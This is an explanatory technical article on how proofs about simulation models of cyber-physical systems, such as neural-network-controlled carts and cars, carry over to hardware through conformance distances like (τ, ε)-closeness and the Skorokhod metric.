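# Conformance between simulation models and hardware: when a proof about a model still holds for the real system

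## What a proof about a model leaves to be shown about the hardware

In the engineering of software-controlled machines, conformance is a stated relation between the behaviour of a model, mathematical or simulated, and the behaviour of the hardware that the model represents. The relation matters because engineers can prove things about a model that they cannot prove about a machine. Equations for a car admit an argument that covers every starting position at once, whereas the car itself can only make one drive after another. Where the two conform closely enough, some of what holds for the equations also holds for the car, perhaps in a weaker form. That step from model to hardware is transfer. *Model Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), a survey of the field, treats a link of this kind as the underlying assumption of model-based development. (A cyber-physical system is one in which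 software and physical processes act on each other, such as a car with cruise control.)

### What a closed-loop proof covers

The plant is the system being controlled, such as a car, a pendulum or an aircraft. A controller takes measurements from the plant and sends commands back to it. The controller is often a neural network, and nobody can check a neural network by reading it. The plant and controller form a closed loop when they are connected so that each command depends on what the plant has just done. Every run of the loop produces a trace, which is a record of its outputs or states over time.

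A closed-loop proof is a statement about all the traces of a model. It starts from a set X₀ of initial states, a set W of permitted disturbances (gusts, sensor noise, whatever the modeller has allowed for) and a requirement φ, and it establishes that

for every x₀ in X₀ and every w in W, the trace from x₀ under w satisfies φ.

Simulation cannot show that every trace misses the unsafe region, because there are infinitely many traces and a simulator produces them one at a time. Verification tools instead compute how whole sets of states evolve. The reachable set at time t contains every state the system can be in at t under the permitted uncertainties. Computing this set exactly is usually impossible, so the tools compute an enclosure, a somewhat larger set that contains it. If the enclosure misses the unsafe region, so does every trace.

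*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round of a yearly friendly competition among such tools, in which four tools worked on twelve benchmarks. One benchmark is a cruise control in which a neural network with five layers of 20 neurons each controls the car's speed. When the car in front brakes suddenly, the gap must stay at least 10 m plus the distance the rear car would travel in 1.4 seconds at its current speed, for the next five seconds. The rear car may start at any speed from 30 to 30.2 m/s and anywhere from 79 to 100 m behind the other. The tool CORA took about three seconds of computing to prove that the requirement holds.

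In that proof, the car's acceleration a obeys da/dt = −2a + 2a_c − 0.0001v², where a_c is the commanded acceleration and v is the speed. The equation leaves out worn brakes, wet asphalt and a radar that loses its target, so the proof does not cover them. In the other benchmarks, the equations are also taken as given. When a benchmark allows for error, the allowance can be tiny, as in a simple car model that includes a disturbance of at most 0.0001 in its acceleration.

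So showing that the hardware satisfies φ requires both the proof and a bound on how far the hardware's behaviour departs from the model's, and the verification does not provide that bound.

### Margin, and a cart that spends it

Engineers often write φ in signal temporal logic (STL), a language for requirements on traces such as "always stay 0.40 m from the wall" or "stop within 3 s". STL formulas are built from predicates, which are inequalities that hold or fail at a single moment, and temporal operators, which extend predicates over an interval. A formula is either true or false on a given trace, and it also has a margin, called robustness in the STL literature, that measures how far the trace is from changing that result. The trace satisfies the requirement if the margin is positive and violates it if the margin is negative, but a margin of zero can mean either.

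*A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (2020) gives the usual rules. Write ρ(φ, t) for the margin of φ at time t:

- for a predicate d ≥ c, the margin is d(t) − c;
- for "always φ" between a and b seconds from now, it is the minimum of ρ(φ, t′) over all t′ from t + a to t + b;
- for "eventually φ" over the same interval, it is the maximum.

"Always" therefore takes the margin of the worst moment and "eventually" that of the best.

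In a hypothetical example, a cart drives around a room at up to 2 m/s under a neural-network controller, and a proof shows that in the model it stays at least 0.40 m from the wall from every permitted start. The margin this leaves for the hardware depends on the requirement. If the cart must always stay at least 0.40 m away, a model trace that comes as close as 0.40 m has zero margin, and the slightest deviation in the hardware could violate the requirement. If the cart only has to avoid touching the wall, every model trace has a margin of at least 0.40 m, which can absorb some deviation between the hardware and the model.

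Suppose that each position of the hardware cart is within 0.25 m of the model's position at the same moment. An error of 0.25 m in position can bring the cart at most 0.25 m closer to the wall, so

hardware clearance ≥ model clearance − error ≥ 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15 m.

The property has transferred to the hardware in a weakened form. If the bound on the error is 0.45 m instead, the same subtraction gives −0.05 m, and the proof about the model is no longer a reason to think the hardware is safe. The hardware may still be safe, perhaps because the large errors occur only in the middle of the room or always point away from the wall.

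Comparing positions at the same moment makes the distance sensitive to timing. At 2 m/s, a hardware cart that follows exactly the model's path but runs 0.1 s late is 0.20 m from its position in the model. That uses up most of the 0.25 m, even though the delay may be harmless. For this reason, some distances tolerate small shifts in time.

The subtraction also works for requirements other than avoiding walls. *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) proves it for metric temporal logic, a close relative of STL: if a trace has a nonzero margin ε, every trace that stays less than |ε| away from it at all times gets the same verdict. The paper defines the margin of a predicate as the distance from the current output to the edge of the set where the predicate holds. The simpler margin d(t) − c agrees with this when d is itself a distance,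 as with the cart. If d is the square of the clearance, for example, the two differ, and subtracting metres from d(t) − c would be meaningless.

The recursive rules can also understate the true tolerance. In an example from Fainekos and Pappas, a trace stays at 0 under the requirement "always in (−1, 2) or in (−2, 1)". The trace could move by 2 in either direction before breaking the requirement, but the rules give a margin of 1 because they measure the distance to the edge of each interval separately. The rules are exact for satisfied requirements built only from "and" and "always", like the cart's. In other cases, an understated margin is safe to rely on, though using it may mean rejecting hardware that would have passed under the true tolerance.

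### Verification and validation

Muzy (2026), in *Modeling and Simulation Based Engineering in the Context of Cyber-Physical Systems*, distinguishes behavioural verification from behavioural validation. Verification checks whether a model admits behaviours that satisfy the specified properties. Validation compares the behaviour observed when the system runs with the behaviour expected of it, to check whether the model describes the machine. Muzy criticizes existing formal methods for verifying models without formalizing the conditions under which the guarantee carries over to a physical system.

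The word "verification" may mislead readers who come from scientific computing. In the National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012), it means determining how accurately a computer program solves a model's equations. A program can pass that test even if its solution shows the modeled system driving into the wall. Work on closed-loop proofs uses the word in Muzy's sense.

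A model can pass verification without describing any real machine. One of the competition's benchmarks is an inverted pendulum with friction set to zero and gravity set to 1, whereas the quadrotor benchmark uses 9.81. CORA verified the pendulum benchmark in about four seconds. The result holds for those equations, and no one claims that it holds for a pendulum in a laboratory.

*Case Study* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2019) tests verified controllers on a real racing car. The car drives along a hallway and around a right-angled corner, with a neural network turning LiDAR readings (distances measured by laser along many rays) into steering commands. The model combined equations of motion for the car with a geometrical formula for the distance that each ray should return, given the walls. Using a tool named Verisig, Ivanov and colleagues proved for several networks that the modelled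 car never comes within 0.3 m of a wall during a seven-second run. They then drove the real car in a hallway of the same dimensions, ten runs per network, and counted a run as safe if the car did not hit a wall, a laxer requirement than the one they had proved.

One of the verified networks was safe in nine runs out of ten when most reflective surfaces were covered, but in none when the hallway was left as it was. A laser ray that strikes a reflective surface can bounce away, and the reading then looks as if there were no obstacle in that direction. The geometrical formula for the sensor did not include such rays. When Ivanov and colleagues deleted five rays near the corner in simulation, only 24% of the same network's simulated runs ended safely. So the proof was sound, and the error was in the sensor model.

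Their own counts make it doubtful that verification is strongly correlated with safe performance, as they conclude from the runs with covered surfaces, about 90% of which were safe. Verisig had verified seven of the twelve networks that they drove with 21 LiDAR rays, and these seven were safe in 64 of 70 runs with the surfaces covered. The five that it had failed to verify were safe in 45 of 50, practically the same rate. In the unmodified hallway, the verified networks were safe in 47 of 70 runs and the others in 29 of 50. The covered runs do support the LiDAR model in the absence of reflections, which is a validation result.

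### Three routes to the missing premise

The cart example shows one way to supply the premise. We bound the distance between the hardware's traces and the model's, then subtract that bound from the margin by which the model meets the requirement. The proof stays the same, but we have to choose a distance that suits the requirement and find a bound that holds even for runs nobody has made yet.

Another approach is to enlarge the model until its possible behaviours include all of the hardware's, typically by adding disturbances to W, and then prove the requirement again for the enlarged model. This proof needs no margin to carry over to the hardware, because it already covers the hardware's traces. However, more disturbance makes the reachable sets larger, and a tool can fail to bound them tightly enough to prove the requirement. On a spacecraft-docking benchmark, CORA's simulated runs looked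 stable, but the enclosure it computed grew until it could prove nothing.

Enlargement also depends on having allowed for the right kind of error. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, took a controller for a small wheeled robot that an earlier method had designed with an allowance for the gap between a simple model and a detailed simulator. The earlier method assumed that the simulator would respond identically each time. With random variation in the simulator, 44 of 1,000 runs from one and the same starting point ended in a collision. (Here the detailed simulator stands in for the hardware, as it does in much of this literature, and its own fidelity remains an assumption.)

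The remaining approach compares outcomes statistically instead of matching individual traces. Engineers run the model and the hardware many times and compare how often, or by what margin, each meets the requirement. The simulated and real carts never need to be in the same place at the same time. However, the conclusion is about probabilities, and it applies to new runs only if they arise in the same way as the sampled ones.

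### Why not test the requirement on the hardware?

In *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Abbas, Hoxha and colleagues (2014) address an objection to their own approach, that the model seems unnecessary if all anyone wants is a cart that stays clear of the wall. They call the more concrete of the two systems the implementation, which may be hardware or just a more detailed model, and they give three reasons for not simply checking the requirement on it.

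It may be impossible to verify the implementation formally, for instance when a component comes from an outside supplier and can be observed only in limited ways. Parts of the requirement may also be written only in plain-language test plans, or be implicit in a suite of tests, rather than stated formally. Much of the behaviour of any complex machine is not specified at all. A hardware cart could keep the required 0.40 m from the wall on every run while shuddering from side to side, which no requirement mentions because nobody thought to forbid it. The cart would pass a check of the requirement, but comparing its motion with the model's smooth motion could reveal the shuddering.

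The argument from unspecified behaviour is the best of these, but it holds only as far as people have examined the model. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that confidence in the implementation then derives from confidence in the model, so a shudder that also appears in the model will not show up as a failure of conformance. The argument about suppliers' components is weaker than it looks, because it rules out a formal proof about the implementation but still lets anyone run the cart and see whether it hits the wall.

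Testing alone gives limited assurance. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) reports no collisions in 18 runs of a physical indoor robot with a separately verified safety module, compared with a collision rate of 27.8% with the module switched off. But if the runs were independent, the collision-free runs are still compatible at 95% confidence with a true collision rate of up to about 15%. Verifying the module gives stronger assurance, but only while the safety sensors are properly calibrated, which is another assumption about the hardware.

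A conformance bound of 0.25 m also has to hold on runs that nobody has made. The same bound can be reused for every requirement proved on the model for the same conditions, including requirements written later, provided the margin is large enough. But it can force the hardware to match the model more closely than the task requires. A hardware cart that brakes half a metre earlier than its model fails the 0.25 m bound, even though it is safer. Abbas and colleagues concede that their general notion of conformance will reject some pairs of systems that a notion fitted to the application would accept.

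## Measuring the distance between a simulated and a recorded trace

In the cart example, whether the proof carried over depended on a bound of 0.25 m on the position error. Engineers derive such bounds from paired runs, in which they start the hardware and the model from the same initial condition, feed both the same inputs, and compare the two traces. Below, x is the model's trace, y is the hardware's, and |x(t) − y(t)| is the distance between their values at time t. Several measures condense these distances into one number, and they can give very different results for the same pair of traces.

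### Average error and largest error

The average error over a run of T seconds is

(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ |x(t) − y(t)| dt.

The average error is a reasonable measure of overall fit, but it hides short excursions. Suppose the two carts coincide throughout a 10-second run except for 0.2 s, when the hardware cart is 0.5 m off. The average error is only 0.01 m, yet if the model cart was 0.40 m from the wall at that moment, the hardware cart may have hit it. Squaring the errors before averaging gives large ones more weight, but the root-mean-square error is still only 0.07 m. Dynamic time warping, which is popular in signal processing, first lines the traces up in time. *Computing the Skorokhod Distance between Polygonal Traces* (Majumdar and Prabhu, 2014) notes that this method also adds up the differences instead of taking the largest. It can therefore hide short excursions too.

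The largest pointwise error,

max over t of |x(t) − y(t)|,

is 0.5 m in this example, and it is the number that the subtraction in the cart example needs. Its weakness is timing, as with the cart that runs 0.1 s late and is therefore 0.2 m off at 2 m/s. Shifting the whole hardware trace by 0.1 s before comparing would cure this case. But a constant shift is often not enough, according to Deshmukh, Majumdar and Prabhu (2015), in *Quantifying Conformance using the Skorokhod Metric*, because timing errors vary along the run, for instance when a component has jitter or when one simulator uses fixed time steps and the other adaptive ones.

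Pointwise error is a much worse measure of distance when the system has impacts. In *Distance function design and Lyapunov techniques for the stability of hybrid trajectories*, Biemond, Heemels and colleagues (2015) simulate a ball that leaves the floor at 10 m/s and bounces without losing energy, so each impact changes its velocity from −10 to +10 m/s. A second ball starts at 3 m/s, and a controller steers it towards the first ball's motion. The balls' impact times converge, and their heights and velocities also converge between impacts. The pointwise error still jumps to about 20 m/s around each impact, because one ball is briefly moving up while the other is still coming down. As the balls synchronize, these jumps last less time but do not get smaller. When the balls hit the floor a millisecond apart, their velocities briefly differ by about 20 m/s, though their heights never differ by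 more than about a centimetre.

Near an impact, some researchers compare only positions. Biemond and colleagues instead construct a distance that is zero between the state just before a jump and the state just after it. This requires knowing the rule for the jump, and the resulting function violates the triangle inequality (the distance from A to C can exceed the distances from A to B and B to C combined). With a recording from hardware, it is simpler to match each point in one trace to a point in the other that may have a slightly different time.

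### (τ, ε)-closeness

Abbas and colleagues do this with two tolerances, τ for time and ε for value. Each sample in a trace carries its time t and a counter j of the jumps so far, such as bounces or gear changes. For a test of duration T with at most J jumps, the traces are (τ, ε)-close if

- for every sample of x at (t, j) with t ≤ T and j ≤ J, there is a sample of y at (s, j) with |t − s| < τ and |x(t, j) − y(s, j)| < ε;
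- the same holds with x and y exchanged.

Without the second condition, a hardware cart could make all of the model's moves, also dash to the wall and back, and still count as close to the model, because the points recorded during the dash would not need matching points in the simulated trace.

In the delayed cart example, every position has an exact counterpart 0.1 s away, so the traces are (τ, ε)-close for any τ above 0.1 s and any positive ε. The recording has to run a little past T, or the model's last positions will have no counterparts. The bouncing balls' traces are also close under this definition, because the model ball just after its bounce has a counterpart in the hardware ball just after its own bounce, a millisecond later.

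The jump counter keeps states before a bounce from being matched with states after it. *Hybrid Set-Seeking Systems* (2025) uses the same device for solutions whose jump times differ, comparing their graphs only where the number of jumps agrees. But the counter records how many switches have happened, not which mode the system is in, so two systems in different modes can still match. And if the hardware ball makes one tiny extra bounce, its counter stays one ahead for the rest of the run, so later points have no match no matter how similar the motion is.

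Khakpour and Mousavi drop the condition as too strong in *Notions of Conformance Testing for Cyber-Physical Systems*. In their view, its main purpose is to detect Zeno behaviour, meaning infinitely many jumps in a finite time, as with an idealized ball whose bounces get ever shorter. When the jumps can't be observed, Abbas and colleagues also omit the counter and treat the system as if it had a single mode. Jumps are likely to be unobservable in most hardware with few sensors.

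Hybrid input-output conformance, which Michiel van Osch developed earlier, is an exact counterpart of (τ, ε)-closeness. Abbas and colleagues describe it as the case τ = ε = 0. After any history that the model allows, the hardware may emit only discrete outputs (messages, switching signals) that the model could emit. Its continuous outputs must also be among the model's, for every continuous input that the model covers. In *Towards an Approximate Conformance Relation for Hybrid I/O Automata* (2016), Mohaqeqi and Mousavi call such exactness impractical because building and testing a machine always introduces small inaccuracies.

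They also point out that closeness in the approximate version ignores discrete actions, so a thermostat that sends an OFF signal can conform to one that never does, provided that the temperatures are similar. They fix this by encoding each action as a signal with the values 0 and ∞, so that no finite ε can make up for a missing action. The resulting relation's tolerances add up along a chain of models, which matters when engineers compare a simple model with a detailed simulator and then the simulator with the hardware. In *Conformance Testing of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Mohaqeqi, Mousavi and Taha (2014) prove that two of the existing theories coincide under certain assumptions.

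### Points in the wrong order, and the Skorokhod distance

(τ, ε)-closeness matches each point in one trace to a point in the other independently, so the matches need not preserve order in time. Suppose the model cart drives steadily at 2 m/s. The hardware cart keeps up with it to the 1.00 m mark, rolls back to 0.90 m at 2 m/s, and then drives forward again at 2 m/s. The detour takes 0.1 s. At every moment the hardware cart is somewhere the model cart was at most 0.1 s earlier, and it passes through each of the model cart's positions at most 0.1 s after the model cart does. For τ just above 0.1 s, the traces are therefore (τ, ε)-close for every positive ε, as they were for the cart that was only late, so the definition does not distinguish a delay from a reversal.

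The Skorokhod distance can, because it matches the traces by stretching and squeezing one time axis as a whole. A retiming r is a continuous, strictly increasing function that maps the duration of one trace onto that of the other. The distance is

D(x, y) = min over r of max( max over t of |r(t) − t|, max over t of |x(t) − y(r(t))| ),

where "min" is strictly speaking an infimum. The first term is the largest shift in time that the retiming makes, and the second is the largest difference in value that remains afterwards.

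Since r is increasing, it matches any two moments on the hardware's trace to two moments on the model's trace in the same order. The hardware cart is at 1.00 m and later at 0.90 m. The model cart never moves backwards, so its position at the second matched moment is at least as far along as at the first. If the first position is less than 0.05 m from 1.00 m, both are beyond 0.95 m, and the second is more than 0.05 m from 0.90 m. Every retiming therefore leaves an error of at least 0.05 m, however little we penalize shifts in time.

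The formula compares seconds with metres, so the user has to choose how heavily to penalize shifts in time. If one second counts as much as one metre, the distance for the cart that is simply 0.1 s late is about 0.067. The best retiming removes 0.067 s of the delay and leaves 0.033 s, which at 2 m/s is a position error of 0.067 m. If a second counts for less, the distance shrinks. (τ, ε)-closeness avoids this choice by keeping the two tolerances separate, but it doesn't give a single number.

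### Computing the two distances

For a fixed τ, the smallest workable ε follows directly from the definition. Take a model sample xᵢ at time tᵢ. It needs at least one hardware sample within τ of tᵢ that differs from it by less than ε, and there is one exactly when the smallest difference in that window is below ε. This has to be true for every sample, so the largest of these smallest differences must be below ε:

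ε₁(τ) = max over i of ( min over k with |sₖ − tᵢ| < τ of |xᵢ − yₖ| ).

Swapping the two traces gives ε₂(τ). The traces are close for every ε greater than both ε₁(τ) and ε₂(τ). If the samples include jump counters, k ranges only over samples with the same count.

Here is the delayed cart over four samples, with τ = 0.15 s:

| Time (s) | Model (m) | Hardware (m) | Smallest difference, model sample to hardware (m) | Smallest difference, hardware sample to model (m) |
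|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |

The distance is 0.2 m only because the recording stops before the hardware reaches 0.6 m. One more hardware sample at 0.4 s would reduce it to zero.

Abbas and colleagues print this formula with "min" and "max" swapped. That version would give an ε of 0, for any τ below one second, to two carts that stand side by side for the first second and then drive to opposite walls. The swap must be a slip, because their own encoding of closeness in temporal logic leads to the right order. The encoding requires that, at every time, at least one shifted copy of the other trace is within ε. By the usual rules, its margin is the minimum over time of the maximum over shifts of (ε − difference), which equals ε minus the maximum over time of the minimum difference over shifts.

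Increasing τ never increases ε(τ), so there is usually a range of best pairs rather than a single one. Araujo, Carvalho and colleagues, in *Sound Conformance Testing for Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the example of a faulty thermostat. With τ fixed at 0.1 s, conformance requires an ε of 3.6 degrees, and with ε fixed at 3 degrees, it requires a τ of 1.5 s.

The Skorokhod distance can't be computed by trying every retiming, because there are infinitely many. Majumdar and Prabhu instead treat time as an extra coordinate, so that each trace becomes a curve of (value, time) points. They define the distance between two points as the larger of the value difference and the time difference. The Skorokhod distance then equals the Fréchet distance between the curves, which is the length of the shortest rope that can connect two walkers, one on each curve, as they go from start to finish at varying speeds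 without turning back.

The algorithm joins the samples with straight segments and decides whether the distance is at most some given δ. It builds on a method that Alt and Godau sketched in 1995 for curves in the plane:

1. Draw a grid with one column for each segment of x and one row for each segment of y.
2. In each cell, mark the pairs of points that are within δ of each other.
3. Look for a path through the marked region from the bottom left corner of the grid to the top right corner that never goes left or down. If there is one, the distance is at most δ.

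The marked region in each cell is convex, so the algorithm only has to track which stretch of each cell's edge such a path can reach. The running time is proportional to m · m′ · n for traces with m and m′ segments and n outputs. Bisecting over δ with this test then gives the distance. Deshmukh and colleagues start the bisection from the pointwise error, which is an upper limit because leaving the time axis unchanged is also a retiming.

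In their windowed version, segment i of one trace can match only segments i − W to i + W of the other. This reduces the time for one test to the order of (m + m′) · n · W and allows the test to process samples as they arrive. The windowed value is an upper bound on the true distance, because ruling out some retimings cannot lower the minimum.

They tested this on a model of two water tanks that share an inlet pipe, comparing it with a version in which the pipe reacts late. Each trace had 2,001 samples over 100 seconds. When they widened the window from 20 to 100 segments (1 to 5 seconds), the average distance fell from 8.58 to 7.72 and the average computing time rose from 0.81 to 3.77 seconds. With the widest window, the distance was up to 38% below the pointwise error.

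### What happens between the samples

A recording contains samples, and the hardware may do something else between them. If Δ bounds the distance between each true trace and the straight-line interpolation of its samples, the triangle inequality gives

D(x, y) ≤ D(interpolated x, interpolated y) + 2Δ,

which is the correction that Deshmukh and colleagues use. For a cart that never exceeds 2 m/s and samples taken every 0.01 s, Δ is at most 0.01 m, so the correction is 0.02 m. This relies on knowing the hardware's top speed, which the samples alone do not reveal. For the velocity of a bouncing ball, the correction is useless. The interpolation passes through zero on its way from −10 to +10 m/s, and the true velocity is never anywhere near zero at an impact. Δ is therefore about 10 m/s and the correction about 20 m/s, as bad as the pointwise error that the retiming was supposed to avoid.

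Sampling can also cause a test to reject hardware that conforms. Mohaqeqi and Mousavi, in *Sound Test-Suites for Cyber-Physical Systems*, call a test suite sound if it never does this, and they show that the obvious test, which compares samples of the two traces, is unsound. Suppose the hardware trace of a thermostat is the model's trace moved up by 4 degrees and delayed by 0.2 s. The traces are (τ, ε)-close for τ = 1 s and ε = 4 degrees, but only the model's peak is within 4 degrees of the hardware's peak. With samples every 0.03 s, no two samples are exactly 0.2 s apart, so a test that samples the hardware's peak misses the model's peak and rejects the hardware. Sampling faster does not solve the problem in general. For any sampling period, and any model whose output has an ordinary peak or trough, Mohaqeqi and Mousavi construct a conforming system that the test rejects.

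To fix this, they test with ε + Δₚ instead of ε, where Δₚ is the most that the model's output can change within one sampling period. If the true partner falls between two samples, the one on the side towards the window's centre is still inside the window. Its value differs from the partner's by at most Δₚ, so the hardware passes.

Araujo and colleagues use the tool CORA to compute Δₚ, a correction added to the tolerance ε, from the model's reachable sets. In their thermostat example, the implementation runs 3 degrees too cool and 0.1 s early. Sampling every 0.03 s missed the implementation's peak and gave a gap of 3.6 degrees, so the implementation failed the test with ε = 3. Adding the Δₚ of 0.984 raised the tolerance to 3.984, and the implementation passed. For a fuel controller whose output differed only by a 0.5 s delay, the correction was 0.153.

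A wider tolerance makes a failure trustworthy, but it makes a pass weaker evidence. To carry a proof over to hardware, we must be able to conclude from a pass that the full traces are close. That requires tightening the tolerance instead and bounding how much the hardware's output can change between samples. Araujo and colleagues offer only a conjecture about how much tightening is enough.

### Searching for the worst input

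The distance between two systems is the largest distance between their traces over all permitted initial conditions and inputs. There are too many of these to test one by one, so Abbas and colleagues treat the problem as falsification, a search for one counterexample. They describe each input signal by a few parameters, run both systems on it, and measure how close the traces come to violating (τ, ε)-closeness. An optimizer then uses the result to choose the next input. Any violation proves that the systems are not (τ, ε)-close, and engineers can use it to see where to look for the fault.

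If the search finds nothing, that does not prove the systems are close. The largest distance among the inputs tried is only a lower bound on the distance between the systems, since some untried input may be worse. Describing inputs by a few parameters also excludes some inputs from the search. Abbas and colleagues use simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse candidate to avoid getting stuck. The probability that it finds the worst case approaches 1 as the search continues, but any actual search has to stop at some point.

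A search that finds no violation does not prove that two systems conform, as an experiment by Abbas and colleagues shows. They took a benchmark system with 16 modes and made 15 altered versions of it. Conformance required that, whenever an altered version was in a different mode from the original, the two be back in the same mode within half a second. They ran 20 searches of up to 500 tests on each version. For the three versions with altered vertical switching boundaries, the first test always found a violation. For one version with slightly altered dynamics, only 13 of the 20 searches found a violation, and the other seven used all 500 tests without finding one, even though the system did not conform. No search found a violation in the three versions with altered horizontal boundaries. Abbas and colleagues conclude that these three conform, which may well be true, but they infer it from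 failed searches.

Their fuel-control experiment looked for the smallest ε with τ fixed at 0.01. It compared an engine controller that uses look-up tables with a version simplified for formal analysis, which uses polynomials instead. The outputs were the normalized air-to-fuel ratio and the amount of fuel commanded. A bisection on ε, with a new search over 85-second runs at each step, narrowed the threshold to between 0.7175 and 0.7183. The search found a violation below that range but none above it. The paper reports the two systems as close at this ε, but the search showed only that they are not close at any smaller one. The number is also hard to interpret because it combines a ratio and a fuel quantity in one distance.

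They did the same with a simple model of an automatic transmission and a commercial engine model with 56 states, using engine speed and vehicle speed as outputs. The threshold was about 4.883 over 104 seconds with τ = 0.0005. This number mixes revolutions per minute with miles per hour.

Deshmukh and colleagues search for the input that produces the largest Skorokhod distance. They scale time and value beforehand to make the result easier to interpret. In each of their three case studies, a distance of 1 represents either a stated deviation in time or an equally undesirable deviation in value.

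| Case study | How the two models differ | A distance of 1 means | Largest distance found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft pitch control | Continuous controller, or one that samples at intervals and has a sensor delay | 0.5 s or 0.08 rad | 0.012 at 0.01 s intervals; 0.11 at 0.1 s; 0.39 at 0.3 s; 1.51 at 0.5 s |
| Air-to-fuel ratio control | Strongly nonlinear equations, or polynomial approximations | 0.5 s or 10% of the target ratio | 0.31 at 1,000 rpm; 0.20 at 1,500 rpm; 0.27 at 2,000 rpm |
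| Engine timing | Numerical method for the integral in the controller | 0.1 s or 1% of the output range | 1.04 |

The aircraft result is the most directly useful. Its scale came from what the engineers could accept, which was half a second of extra settling time or an overshoot of 20% of the pitch angle's range. Across the roughly 100 inputs tried, sampling every 0.3 s stayed well within these limits, but sampling every 0.5 s did not.

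Earlier work had found that both models in the air-to-fuel study meet the same requirements on overshoot and settling time. But Deshmukh and colleagues found inputs on which the models' outputs differ noticeably, and they conclude that meeting the same requirements may be too coarse a test of conformance. The general point is fair, but the largest distance they report is less than a third of the deviation they had chosen as the limit.

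The engine-timing models have the same equations and differ only in how a solver computes one integral. The search took 296 simulations and about 11 minutes to find an input for which the distance between their traces exceeded the limit of 1. The excess was only 4%, and the limit was strict. Still, the result means that the choice of solver, which a closed-loop proof about the equations does not cover, can use up an entire error budget before any physical difference is counted.

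These figures are not guaranteed to be lower bounds either, because the windowed algorithm can overestimate the distance between two traces. The largest value found might therefore exceed the true distance between the systems. A wider window reduces that risk but takes longer to compute.

In all of these experiments, both systems were simulations. If one were a physical machine, each of the 296 or 700 tests would require running it, and repeating a run would not reproduce the same trace. The distance would then be a random quantity. *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) studies this case.

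## How a bounded distance carries a proved property to the hardware

In the cart example, we subtracted the largest position error from the model's clearance. The same subtraction works for every STL requirement if we know how much an output error can change each predicate's value.

### The subtraction, proved

Write each predicate as h(y) ≥ 0, where y is the output and h(y) is the predicate's margin. Suppose that h changes by at most H per unit of output:

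|h(u) − h(v)| ≤ H · |u − v| for all outputs u and v.

If a formula contains several predicates, H is the largest of their constants. Let the model's trace x and the hardware's trace y differ by at most ε at every moment. Then for every formula φ built from these predicates, and every time t,

ρ(φ, y, t) ≥ ρ(φ, x, t) − Hε,

where ρ(φ, x, t) is the margin of φ on the trace x at time t.

The proof starts with the predicates and works up to the whole formula, showing at each step that the two margins differ by at most Hε.

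1. For a predicate, the margins are h(x(t)) and h(y(t)). The outputs differ by at most ε, so the margins differ by at most Hε.
2. "Not φ" has the margin of φ with its sign reversed, which leaves the size of the difference unchanged.
3. "φ and ψ" has the smaller of two margins. On the hardware, each of them is at least its model value minus Hε, so the smaller one is too. Exchanging the traces gives the bound in the other direction.
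4. "φ or ψ" has the larger of the two margins, and the same argument applies.
5. "Always" and "eventually" take a minimum or maximum over a window of time instead of over two formulas. The window is the same for both traces, because the formula fixes it.
6. "φ until ψ" within [a, b] requires a moment t′ between t + a and t + b at which ψ holds, with φ holding from t up to t′. Its margin is the maximum over t′ of min( ρ(ψ, t′), min over t″ from t to t′ of ρ(φ, t″) ). This contains only minima and maxima, so the earlier steps cover it.

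The loss doesn't grow with the length of the formula, because a minimum or maximum changes by no more than the largest change among its inputs. A formula nested ten levels deep therefore loses the same Hε as a single predicate.

Qin, Hashemi and colleagues (2023), in *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems*, state the condition for any performance score C, not just the STL margin. If |C(x) − C(y)| ≤ H · d(x, y)^γ for some distance d, then a score of at least c on the model and a distance of at most ε imply a score of at least c − Hε^γ on the hardware. They also consider the integral of the squared output, a common performance measure in control engineering. The distance for this score is the integrated error rather than the largest error, with H = 2M and γ = 1 if the outputs never exceed M in size. The average error is therefore adequate for a requirement about a total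 such as this one, even though it can hide a collision.

For the STL margin and the largest pointwise error, Qin and colleagues give H = 1. This is correct when each predicate's margin is in the same units as the output, but badly scaled predicates can make the result useless. For example, a formula might require the cart to stay clear of the wall, measured in metres, and within 500 cm of its charging dock, measured in centimetres. In the model, the cart stays at least 0.40 m from the wall and at most 400 cm from the dock. The two margins are 0.40 and 100, so the formula's margin is 0.40. But H is now 100, because an error of one metre changes the second predicate by 100. With ε = 0.25 m, the theorem gives 0.40 − 25 = −24.6, which guarantees nothing, even though both requirements would still hold if checked separately. Dividing each predicate by its own constant before computing the margin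 brings H back to 1, and the theorem then gives 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15 m.

Rescaling does not help if the predicate is nonlinear. Suppose someone writes "don't touch the wall" as d² > 0, where d is the clearance, and the model's margin is 0.16. In a room where d can reach 5 m, H is 10, and 0.16 − 2.5 is negative. Writing the requirement in terms of d fixes this.

The theorem compares two traces, but the proof covers every trace of the model. The proof transfers to the hardware only if every hardware run is within ε of some model trace that starts from a permitted state and has only permitted disturbances. Any such trace will do, because the proof covers them all. A paired run provides such a trace for only one hardware run.

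### Late hardware

The pointwise theorem deducts 0.20 m of clearance for the cart that follows the model's path 0.1 s late, although the cart gets no closer to the wall than the model does. Deshmukh and colleagues prove a transfer theorem for the Skorokhod distance that avoids this deduction. They use a logic called TLTL, whose formulas can store the current time in a variable and refer to it later. In TLTL, "Q until R within [a, b]" is written as a formula that stores the current time as s and requires Q to hold until a time t at which R holds and a ≤ t − s ≤ b. The time bounds are then inequalities, like the predicates, and the theorem relaxes both in the same way.

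To relax a formula by δ, first rewrite it so that negations apply only to individual predicates. Then replace

- f ≥ 0 by f + K(δ) ≥ 0,
- f ≤ 0 by f − K(δ) ≤ 0,

where K(δ) is the most that f can change when each of its arguments changes by at most δ. The rest of the formula stays as it was. If the Skorokhod distance between the traces is less than δ and the model's trace satisfies the formula, the hardware's trace satisfies the relaxed formula. Each predicate has its own K, so one in centimetres no longer spoils the others.

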